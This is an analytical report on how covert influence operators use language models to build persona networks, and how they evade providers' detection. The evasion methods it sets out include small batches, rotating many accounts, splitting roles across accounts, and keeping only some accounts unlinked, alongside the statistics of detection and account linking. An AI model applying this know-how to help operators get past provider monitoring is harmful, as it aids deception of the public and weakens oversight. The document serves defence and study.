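# How influence operators evade request-level detection of persona generation

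## What a provider can see when someone asks for personas

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Operators, the people or organisations that run these operations, include governments, political movements and private firms. Much of their work is creating personas. A persona is an invented person with a biography, opinions and a way of writing, in whose name an operator posts content. A persona network is a set of personas run together so that they look like independent people. Operators were creating personas before language models existed. In the 2010s the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, tweeted as a fictional American named Jenna Abrams, and one of these tweets, about Kim Kardashian, was the subject of a short article.

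Language models can now do a good part of that writing. Providers, the companies that run the models and receive the requests, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, try to identify operators among their customers and ban them. The simplest method is request-level detection, which means judging misuse from one request and its answer alone. Operators can evade it in several ways, most of which exploit the fact that a single request for a persona reveals very little.

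### What an operation asks for

An operator needs ordinary writing for a persona: a biography, posts in a steady voice, and replies to other people's posts, often in a language the operator does not write well. The radio station KIOS, in *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), described a China-linked operation whose operators posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts and had ChatGPT write both the posts and the biographies for their X accounts. Another operation, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, often asked for both a post and the comments beneath it, so that a thread with one author looked like a discussion.

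Keeping personas consistent is harder than inventing them. A hundred accounts need a hundred sets of opinions, and somebody has to keep track of what each has already said and to whom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) gives the fullest public description of how an operator handled this. A commercial operator, selling what Anthropic called "influence-as-a-service", ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, each with a persona that had its own political alignment. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to create and maintain the personas, write their replies in the appropriate languages, write prompts for image generators and evaluate the resulting images. Claude also determined whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a specific post by another account.

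The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quoted Anthropic's researchers on how the operator kept records of its personas. The operator managed them in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read and update. The system tracked each persona's attributes, engagement history and narrative themes. The operator used it to run at least four distinct campaigns, which touched European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. The operator also planned for personas to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots.

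With this design, the operator presumably asked the model to invent each persona once, then asked it repeatedly to act as that persona for as long as the account was active. Many of the answers would have contained no propaganda for a provider to detect, such as a decision to ignore a post or a friendly reply to a stranger. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. This fits Anthropic's reading that the operator wanted long-term engagement and was content to promote moderate political views. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, though Anthropic did not confirm that any state was involved.

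A case from 2026 is harder to interpret. That June, Anthropic banned an account it tracks as GTG-54009. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the user was building a commercial surveillance platform, either for or as part of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Much of the work was analysis, in which the user gave Claude batches of roughly 25 social media posts and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. The work also involved more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, and the user asked for posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German written as if by supporters or opponents of the Iranian government.

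Anthropic believed the user was stockpiling the synthetic accounts to deploy later, perhaps to gain the trust of real targets. It caught the project at the pilot stage and does not assess that anyone used the handles operationally. However, its list of indicators also describes the handles as seeded into a "synthetic training corpus", so the user may instead have wanted invented posts by invented Iranians to train or test software that classifies Iranians by camp. This second explanation is an inference from the label, not Anthropic's own view. The surveillance broke Anthropic's rules either way, but the persona requests would look much the same under both explanations, even to an investigator who could see the whole account.

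### Four levels of evidence

A provider can look for evidence at four levels: the single request, the account's history, linked accounts, and what appears online. How much it can establish depends on how far it looks beyond the request.

A single request contains the user's instructions, any text or files that came with them, the language the user wrote in, and the model's answer. Sometimes this is enough to reveal an influence operation. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one user in a China-linked cluster described the social media accounts it operated as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The model can also refuse a blunt request. Anthropic reported that Claude declined to generate fake personas at a large scale for a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria. Such cases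 are easy to detect because the operator is careless or frank.

Account-level monitoring means judging misuse from everything one account has done over time. It can reveal repetition, as well as the reports operators write for their managers. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had established and run the operation, and KIOS quoted OpenAI's finding that the operation's behaviour on social media closely mirrored the review. The short comments they generated about a Taiwanese video game would not have revealed as much. An account's history can also show how operators gained access and who they are. Iranian operators in Anthropic's 2026 report reached Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation.

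Linking means establishing that several accounts belong to the same operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example, an operation OpenAI named Trolling Stone that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some ChatGPT accounts generated articles about the case and others generated comments on those articles. Viewed alone, a commenting account might have belonged to anyone with strong views about a trial, but it was part of a group of accounts, with users in several countries, that divided the work of producing articles and comments. One Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions, apparently meant for a colleague of a user in Pakistan, on how many posts to publish a day and how to make the fake accounts convincing.

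The last kind of evidence comes from outside the provider's own systems. Output matching means comparing text a model produced with text published online. In an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, OpenAI found that a user had generated seven tweets with one prompt and that six of them had then appeared on six different X accounts. That is close to proof of coordination, since six strangers would not independently post tweets from the same batch. Public information can also contradict a persona's biography, even when no text matches. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) described "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, whose Instagram account was based in Iran according to the platform's transparency data.

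A provider's evidence of an influence operation tends to be weak at first and to become strong only late. Anthropic points out that a provider may see an operation while its operators are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees it once the content is circulating. After publication, the provider can no longer observe the operation directly and has to rely on open-source research, industry data and public reporting. Outsiders sometimes supply the first clue too. Two of the nine influence cases in the September 2026 report began with tips, one from investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI.

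### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Public traces also let providers estimate how much an operation mattered. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) while he was an investigator at the analytics firm Graphika, and he later became a principal investigator at OpenAI. He reasoned that researchers watching a live operation cannot measure changes in opinion, but they can observe whether a message spreads from the community where operators planted it to another community, platform or medium. A rating describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move up the scale and back down.

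Most of the cases that providers publish rank low on the scale. OpenAI did not place an operation in Category 5 until October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. That operation was a Russian campaign in Latin America that had probably drawn public comment from politicians in several countries.

| Category | How far the content gets | Example | Rated by |
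|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of tweets praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting point | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Comments from the content farm linked to Rybar | OpenAI |
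| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", an apparently invented scholar, on African news sites | OpenAI |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | The Russian front research centre in Latin America | OpenAI, as reported by CNA |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic National Committee emails | Nimmo |

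Nimmo explicitly distinguished spread from impact, since a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate and see everyone reject it. The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, gives the influence-as-a-service case as an example of an operation that did not need wide exposure. A persona that spends months becoming a trusted member of a group may never produce a breakout, and its low rating would be a poor measure of what it achieved there. A low category is therefore weak grounds for a provider to ignore a persona network.

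### Signals in the request

A signal is an observable feature that is more common in influence operations than in ordinary use. Five signals recur in the published cases and can appear in a single request or a short series of requests.

- Fixed quantities and lengths. The Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets, and the French agency's requests set exact character limits for every article, according to Anthropic. OpenAI saw one China-linked cluster ask for specific bulk quantities of short comments in a colloquial tone.
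- A claimed local identity. Users in another of OpenAI's clusters posed as US-based Chinese immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors. The text has to come from somebody in particular, who lives where the audience lives.
- A mismatch between the language of the prompt and the persona. The same users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments by Americans in English. In Trolling Stone, OpenAI found users who prompted mainly in Russian and wanted Argentinian Spanish.
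- Reused templates. Anthropic found files of doctrine that operators had carried almost verbatim through hundreds of sessions, and a fixed output format that the French agency demanded in every prompt.
- Requests to sound human. The user who generated the "Godsin" material asked for the style of a human journalist, OpenAI reported. In a Russian case described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, operators told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues to their nationality.

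This evidence is better than a laboratory test would provide because it comes from real operations, but it covers only those that somebody caught. If providers find the operators who work in rigid batches and miss the rest, rigid batches will look more typical than they are. The case studies also include no figures for how often innocent customers do the same things, so nobody outside the providers can tell how strong any of these signals is.

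### Why one request rarely settles the matter

Innocent customers do these things too. An advertiser testing slogans might ask for 50, each under a character limit, in the voice of a young parent in Leeds. A software designer might ask for a dozen "user personas" on one template, which is a standard design exercise. Novelists need characters with biographies, prejudices and verbal tics, and dialogue that sounds like speech. A company that sells AI companions has to store each character's history and supply it again in every conversation, which is roughly what the influence-as-a-service operator did with its JSON files. The mismatch of languages is also normal for translators and exporters. Operators can state or imply any of these purposes as a cover story to make a request look legitimate, but innocent and malicious requests are hard to tell apart even when nobody lies about their purpose.

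The rarity of influence operations makes it worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 persona requests serves an operation. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of those requests and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the false-positive rate being the share of innocent requests that it flags. Out of a million persona requests, 100 come from operations and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 999,900 are innocent, and it flags 1% of these too, which is 9,999. The provider now has 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct:

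90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 flags fall on innocent users. Catching more operators barely helps, since even if a detector missed none, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate would help more, but for half the flags to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one mistake in roughly 11,000 innocent requests. It is hard to see how a detector could achieve that when innocent users and operators may send requests that are word for word the same.

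The result depends heavily on the assumed share of operations. If 1 persona request in 100 served an operation, nearly half of the requests flagged by the same detector would serve one. A provider might get closer to that share by checking only bulk requests for political content, but it would miss everything else. Even when only 0.9% of flags are correct, the detector narrows a million requests to about ten thousand and makes operations some 90 times more concentrated among them, which is a reasonable start for an investigation but far too unreliable to justify banning people.

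If the provider ran a second, independent detector with the same error rates over the 10,089 flagged requests, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 wrong ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. A third independent detector would raise that to over 98%. But signals drawn from the same request are seldom independent. An advertiser who triggers one detector by asking for 50 short posts will probably trigger others by reusing a template and asking for a casual tone, because one ordinary job calls for all three. Watching the advertiser for a month produces more flags of the same kind. Political work can also closely resemble marketing. Anthropic found that the Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, in political work and in marketing for retail brands.

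More independent evidence has to come from other activity, such as a work report in the account's history, a colleague's instructions in a linked account, or the same sentences posted under six names on X. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) accordingly describes an approach that looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic takes a similar position, using a different example. A user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that judges one interaction at a time can't reliably tell which. Anthropic therefore uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that human reviewers can see the overall pattern of use. It used this technique, along with classifiers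 and other tools, in the investigations behind its 2025 report. The technique can only combine activity that the provider has linked, and an operator can limit how much is linked by spreading the work across many accounts.

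## Spreading the work over many accounts and small batches

A provider that bans people on weak evidence will mostly ban innocent ones, so it has to act only when the evidence passes a threshold. An operator can stay below that threshold without changing the propaganda. Asking for two posts at a time instead of 50 removes the suspicious quantity from each request, and moving to a new account after a few requests keeps every account's history short. The total evidence stays the same or grows, but each request or account contains very little of it.

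Operators need both small batches and many accounts to evade request-level and account-level detection, and combining them is expensive. An operator who wants 500 posts and asks for two at a time has to send 250 requests, which account-level monitoring can count if they all come from one account. Opening many accounts doesn't make a request for 50 posts any less conspicuous.

### One operator, 29 accounts

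The clearest documented case of account rotation is an operation in Bangladesh that Anthropic tracks as GTG-54006. One person in Gaibandha District fabricated Bengali-language news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and used 29 Claude accounts one after another. A custom program repeatedly requested the same batch of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator said the material was for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

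The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts in roughly 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator divided them evenly. An investigator who opened an average account would have seen about 50 headlines and ten stories, enough to look suspicious but not enough to reveal mass production. Rotating accounts hid the operation's scale and duration but not its format, because one program produced every batch. Anthropic lists that format among the operation's indicators. The company found the accounts through its own investigations and has not explained which signal first connected them.

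According to Anthropic, the operator rotated accounts to evade platform limits and detection. The limits presumably include usage caps, so the operator may have used some of the 29 accounts to get more output rather than to avoid detection, though the effect on monitoring is the same.

A malware developer took account rotation further than any influence operation in published reports. In a case named ScopeCreep, OpenAI found a Russian-speaking user who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. OpenAI still linked the accounts and banned them.

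### Parallel accounts and separate roles

Operators can also run several accounts at once. Ten accounts making five requests a day each attract less attention than one making 50, but they form a group doing similar work in the same weeks. Such a group is not necessarily an attempt to hide. OpenAI thought that one China-linked cluster, which generated comments about American data centres, probably belonged to a private technology company's social media team, which would have several accounts anyway. The four accounts that Anthropic removed for producing Russian state-media content belonged to different people working for different outlets. Ordinary marketing agencies show much the same pattern, so parallel activity is weak evidence unless something else connects the accounts.

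In Trolling Stone, the campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, the operators used some accounts to write articles and others to write the comments on them. The comments on a single post sometimes came from different accounts. OpenAI traced the users to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also to Argentina and Kazakhstan. The articles included short pieces on general Argentinian news, for Facebook pages that posed as local outlets, and pieces about Rudnev translated from Russian.

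This separation hides the connection between an article and the comments that praise it. An account that writes only local news, for instance, could belong to a small publisher. In the campaign against the magazine *Rolling Stone*, whose Argentinian edition had reported on Rudnev, each step looked like an ordinary writing or editing job when seen alone. A Russian-speaking user edited an article that purported to refute the magazine's coverage. The article appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and some of the operation's comments then cited it.

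The comments still had to appear together in public, because they were useless unless posted under the right article. Facebook's transparency settings also showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed pages that claimed to be Argentinian, and all six pages were created on the same two days in October 2025. Dividing the work also left evidence in ChatGPT, since people in different countries had to tell each other what to do. The user in Pakistan asked the model for help with instructions, far more incriminating than any of the comments, that required 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress reports.

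It is unclear whether the operators separated the roles to evade OpenAI. OpenAI connected the user in Pakistan to a for-hire business, and hiring a contractor to supply comments creates the same division of labour even if the client never thinks about detection.

### Why deliberately small batches are mostly an inference

Most published operations requested many items at once. The Bangladeshi program requested 33 items per batch, and the Kenyan operator requested 50 posts. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes accounts that generated short political comments in bulk, in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The accounts were connected to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. ScopeCreep is the closest documented example of deliberately small use, but it was not an influence operation.

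Operators do understand the principle. In the data-centre case, OpenAI found a work report that recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate to avoid detection by Facebook. The same people would plausibly apply the idea to their AI provider, but nobody has documented them doing so.

Published cases are a poor guide to how common small batches are, because a provider can only describe the operators it has caught. Suppose 100 operators use large batches and 100 use small ones, and a provider catches 40% of the first group and 2% of the second. Then 40 of the 42 cases it publishes, or 95%, will involve large batches. A reader would conclude that operators rarely use small batches, when half do.

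Published counts of accounts per operation have a similar bias. If a provider links five accounts and misses 20 more, it publishes a figure of five, so every such figure is a minimum. Often providers publish no figure. CNA noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October 2026.

It is also possible that most operators don't bother to spread their work over many accounts. In five of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes removing a single account. One of the five belonged to the French advertising agency, whose network published at least 8,913 articles. A firm that relies on one account for work on that scale either doesn't expect the provider to examine the account's history or doesn't much mind losing it. This is decent evidence that some large operators were careless, but it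 cannot show how many others were careful.

### What linking is worth

A simple calculation shows how much an operator gains by splitting requests, and how much a provider regains by linking them. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the odds that a customer is an operator are 1 to 10,000 before the provider has read anything. Suppose also that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an operator as from an innocent customer. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods, each such request doubles the odds. After *n* requests:

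odds = 2ⁿ / 10,000

| Requests the provider can put together | Odds that the customer is an operator | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2,500 | 0.04% |
| 10 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | about 105 to 1 | 99% |

If an operator sends all 20 requests from one account, the odds that the account belongs to an operator are 105 to 1. If the same requests are spread over ten accounts, the odds for each account are 1 to 2,500, far too low to justify a ban. Linking all ten accounts restores the odds to 105 to 1, but linking only five gives about 1 to 10, roughly a thousandth of the full odds, because the evidence from each request multiplies. The provider therefore has to link most of the accounts, so an operator can evade detection by keeping only some of them separate.

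The doubling assumes that each request is fresh evidence, which requests from one template are not. If the 20 requests contain only five independent pieces of evidence, the odds are 32 to 10,000, or about 1 to 312, even with perfect linking. Applied to the roughly 100 batches in the Bangladeshi case, the formula would give odds of about 10²⁶ to 1, a degree of certainty that nobody could have about a customer. The hundredth batch from the same program adds almost nothing to the ninety-ninth. (A single batch of invented political news is of course worth much more than one doubling.)

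The strength of the signal also matters. If each request is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an operator, 20 requests leave the odds at about 1 to 260, and it takes 51 to pass even odds. Weak signals can still add up, but only over long histories, which rotation prevents.

The calculation also assumes that the links are certain. Suppose that the provider, having weighed everything it knows, is 90% confident that the ten accounts have one owner. If it is wrong, each account has to stand on its own two requests:

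0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 0.04% ≈ 89%

The odds fall from 105 to 1 to about 8 to 1. At 50% confidence in the links, they fall to roughly even. The provider can't be much more confident that it has found an operator than it is in the links. A wrong link also harms an innocent customer, whose odds of 1 to 2,500 are then combined with the evidence against nine other accounts. A provider that links accounts because they share a template, and then counts the template again as evidence of misuse, will be overconfident.

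If a provider can reliably link ten accounts to one customer, that link is itself suspicious, because few ordinary customers have that many. However, a proxy service, which resells access to many customers, would also have that many accounts.

### What splitting costs the operator

Operators must register every account and, on a paid plan, provide a means of payment. Those in countries that providers do not serve need more, which is why the Iranian operators that Anthropic caught had VPNs and foreign phone numbers. The expense grows quickly as the batches shrink and the work requires more accounts. The Bangladeshi operator generated about 3,300 items with 29 accounts. At one item per request and two requests per account, the same output would have taken 1,650 accounts.

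Keeping personas consistent is the harder problem for persona networks, because a new account has no record of the persona. The operator has to store that record elsewhere and supply it each time, as the influence-as-a-service operator could have done with its JSON files. But the same biography then appears in several accounts, and the provider can match it across them. Participants in GTG-84006, a network aligned with an Iranian opposition group, instead kept their shared instructions in an AI agent's memory files. Alternatively, an operator can keep each persona permanently on its own account, which avoids repeating the biography but lets a history build up.

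The Bangladeshi operator largely avoided this problem because each fabricated headline could be written without a record of earlier ones. The best-documented case of heavy rotation is therefore one in which rotation was unusually easy. Rotation would be considerably harder for an operator who wants a persona to spend a year gaining the trust of a Facebook group.

### Identity checks and limits on new accounts

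Providers can make it harder to spread work over many accounts by making accounts harder to obtain. In 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API, which lets customers' software call a model. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. At that pace, one person would have needed almost seven years to verify 29 organisations. As of August 2026, the rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* are stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. Some products require business verification, for which OpenAI may check official registration or tax records.

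These rules leave a large gap for persona networks. Customers who do not pass verification keep the access they already have, and an operator does not need the most advanced model to write an angry comment about a magazine. The one-person rule would stop mass registration only if OpenAI required verification for ordinary text generation, which it does not.

Anthropic started checking identities in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A company called Persona carries out the checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. They need a physical government ID, not a scan or photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide a legal name, an address and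 a registration number.

An updated privacy policy followed on 8 July. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the update concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The Miami Herald noted that the company's own wording is broader because it also mentions the routine checks. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to it-daily's *New Anthropic Policy*. The Bangladeshi operator's program used the API, so this policy would not have applied to it, though Anthropic's business verification might have.

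Asking for identification is milder than a ban, so a provider can justify it on weaker evidence. At odds of 1 to 10, it would inconvenience ten innocent customers for every operator. At 1 to 2,500, it would inconvenience 2,500, so even this measure would do little against an operator who keeps every account at two requests. Verification may be more useful for linking accounts. OpenAI can presumably enforce its one-person rule only by comparing documents or faces across accounts, and a bank card that pays for several accounts would also link them. Anthropic's published reports on its influence cases do not mention payment records, so how much these help in practice is unknown.

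Identity checks are least effective against operators that have employees, because a firm with 20 employees can truthfully verify 20 accounts. CNA reported that the Russian operation OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

Limits on new accounts have a different weakness. If a provider allowed each new account only two batches, the Bangladeshi operator would have needed 50 accounts instead of 29, but each account would also have had a shorter history, which is what operators want from rotation. Such limits help when opening an account is expensive or when the provider is good at linking accounts run by the same operator. Otherwise, they mostly lead operators to rotate accounts.

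### Objections on privacy and access

Nearly everyone who has to pass these checks is innocent, and a passport and a face scan are a lot to ask of someone who wants help with an email. SC Media noted that users had criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, raised the possibility that a verification partner might go bankrupt or be hacked and that customers' biometric data would then be sold. Illinois gives such facial data special legal protection. To address some of these worries, Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, makes no copies and promises not to train models on them. This limits what Anthropic can do with the data, but Persona still holds images of passports and faces that someone could steal.

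Checks can also exclude people because of where they come from. In late October 2026, UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* relayed complaints from Russian passport holders who had lost their accounts after verification, including some who lived in countries where Claude is available. Others had passed verification with Russian driving licences. These are users' own reports, and Anthropic had not explained the blocks. The concern is still reasonable, because an exiled journalist may well use a VPN and a foreign phone number, as the Iranian operators did, and has better reasons than most people to avoid handing over a passport.

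The most general objection is that determined operators will get round the checks while honest users bear the burden. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case against broad know-your-customer rules, which would require AI companies to identify and monitor their customers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits into smaller sums. The essay argues that spreading AI tasks over several accounts is cheaper than splitting deposits and much harder to spot. It adds that the banking rules cost $59 billion in a single year and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority. It also argues that researchers and journalists will ask fewer questions if they know that companies record them for possible government review.

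The comparison with split deposits is apt, and the argument is convincing against any check that relies on customers to describe their own purposes, since operators will lie. The argument is weaker against a rule that ties each account to one physical document, because every extra account then requires another person. The banking figures come from compulsory mass reporting, so they are a poor guide to checks on the few accounts a provider already suspects. The essay's main example is cybersecurity work, not political writing, and the essay accepts identity checks for early access to the most capable systems.

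### Operators who return after a ban

A ban achieves little if the operator can open a new account the same afternoon, so providers also look for people they have already removed. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning new accounts that produced content for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. The operators still combined propaganda with advertising for what looked like Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling, but now generated far fewer images and more text, including scripts for short videos that they produced with other companies' tools.

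A detector tuned to the unusually heavy image generation of 2024 would probably have missed them, but one that recognised the outlets would have caught them. The main "Newstop Africa" account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, so the operators gained little by keeping the brand and would have lost almost no audience by starting again under another name. OpenAI might then have taken them for a new operation. The known cases of operators returning are therefore likely to be those in which they kept something recognisable. OpenAI's June 2025 report listed another returning operation, STORM-2035. A tip from OpenAI about a returning operator also led Anthropic to the Kenyan account.

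A provider needs less evidence to identify an operator it has caught before. If an account resembles a banned operation closely enough to start at odds of 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10,000, seven doublings bring it past even odds, compared with 14 for a stranger's account. Two requests raise the odds only to 1 to 25, so a returning operator who uses each account very briefly remains hard to catch without linking the accounts. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again and has built detections around the operation's behaviour. Their success depends on how much of that behaviour the operator carries over to the new accounts. Researchers have begun to test how reliably a provider can link accounts from their requests alone.

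## How well split activity can be rejoined from the requests

If an operator uses a new email address, payment method and internet connection for every account, a provider can link the accounts only through the content of their requests. The requests may still resemble each other because one operator wrote them all with one aim. The provider can use this resemblance to link the accounts only if their requests are more alike than those of unrelated customers.

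### From requests to a short list of accounts

Comparing the wording of requests does not work well, since malicious requests can be worded much like innocent ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) gives this as the reason for first converting each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a request for an angry comment about a hospital closure ends up near a request for a furious post about a clinic shutting down, and far from a question about spreadsheets.

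The provider then combines the embeddings of each account's requests into a profile of what the account asks about. Most profiles are alike because many people want help with emails and code. The provider therefore subtracts what ordinary users asked for in recent weeks, which leaves what is unusual about each account.

Next the provider looks for accounts that are unusual in the same way. Comparing accounts in pairs is unreliable, because 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs. If one innocent pair in a million is as alike as two accounts run by the same operator, the provider will find about 50 innocent pairs. Twenty accounts that all differ from normal traffic in the same direction are much less likely to be a coincidence, so the better tests score groups rather than pairs.

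The provider also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. It can calculate the highest group score in each of many past weeks and set the threshold so that it would have raised an alarm in only 1% of them. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers detection power, the share of real campaigns that the monitor catches. When a group's score exceeds the threshold, the provider passes the group's accounts to human reviewers, who can read the conversations and search for the resulting posts online.

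Anthropic has not said whether it found the 29 Bangladeshi accounts this way, so the evidence on how well the method works comes from experiments.

### A test on real conversations

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) reports the most direct test. It covers distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. People who do this without permission also spread their requests over many accounts. Khilar assumed that the provider had already failed to link the accounts through network, payment or device data. The provider could see every request and the traffic of past weeks, but did not know which accounts belonged to the attacker or how many there were. The monitor examined one week at a time. It could raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign, and it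 had to produce a short list of accounts for review.

The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Khilar used about a million messages in English from 98,331 anonymised IP addresses, treating each address as an account, and added 50 attacking accounts to the weeks under test. Together these sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each, which was typical of the ordinary accounts. For an account with *n* requests, the profile was:

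y = Σ^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here ρ is a total calculated from the account's embeddings, μ is the average contribution of one ordinary request in the previous four weeks, and Σ describes how much ordinary requests vary. An account that sends ordinary requests has a profile that resembles random noise, however popular its topics are. The monitor multiplies the profiles of each pair of accounts, and the product is a large positive number when both are unusual in the same way. These products form a matrix, and the monitor picks out the group of accounts that contributes most to its main pattern (those with the most weight in the top eigenvector).

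The main test statistic, the two-scale score, compares how tightly the group's requests cluster by broad topic with how tightly they cluster as near-copies:

T = log(broad clustering) − log(fine clustering)

Khilar expected the score to separate distillation, which uses many different questions on one topic, from innocent groups that paste the same text repeatedly. Further tests refuted that explanation, but the score still worked, largely because it is a ratio within one group and changes little when overall traffic changes. Another version, called hollowed selection, leaves out how unusual each account is on its own and measures only whether accounts are unusual in the same direction. Otherwise, one person who asks only about chemistry homework can dominate the result.

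The two-scale score's results depended heavily on what the attacking accounts asked:

| Requests sent by the 50 accounts | Share of weeks in which the monitor caught them |
|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% |
| Real users' prompts from one narrow cluster | 12% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% |

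Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of any of these campaigns. Comparing accounts recovered evidence these monitors had missed, but only when the accounts concentrated on something ordinary users rarely ask about.

### Thresholds fixed in advance and in hindsight

The figures in the table use thresholds fixed in advance from past weeks, as a real provider's would have to be. Khilar also calculated what each detector could have achieved with a threshold set in hindsight, using the very weeks under test, so that exactly 1% of the innocent ones raised an alarm. On that basis the two-scale score caught 80% of the maths campaigns, a test of all traffic together caught 70%, and a test that compares batches of traffic with innocent batches caught 58%. (The 80% comes from a different run from the 93% above, and Khilar treats differences of less than about 15 points between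 runs as noise.)

With thresholds fixed in advance, the gap in false alarms was much wider. The two-scale score raised false alarms in 0.7% of innocent weeks, compared with 2.9% to 14.2% for the other detectors. Most of the other detectors could rank campaigns fairly well, but data from past weeks did not provide a reliable way to set their thresholds. A threshold set once and never updated produced alarms in 12% of later innocent weeks, because what people ask about changes over time.

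Khilar had tuned the detectors on the same weeks used to test them, which tends to make results look better than they are, so Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. Three versions caught the maths campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in just under 2%, about twice the intended rate. Khilar also recorded predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that were wrong. This makes the favourable results easier to believe, though 17 weeks is a small sample.

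Scale is the bigger problem, because attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the total in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When thresholds were chosen in hindsight, one version of the detector still found 93% to 100% of campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but its false-alarm rate never fell below 5% when thresholds were fixed in advance. When attackers held 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no detector that both stayed within the false-alarm limit and caught campaigns reliably.

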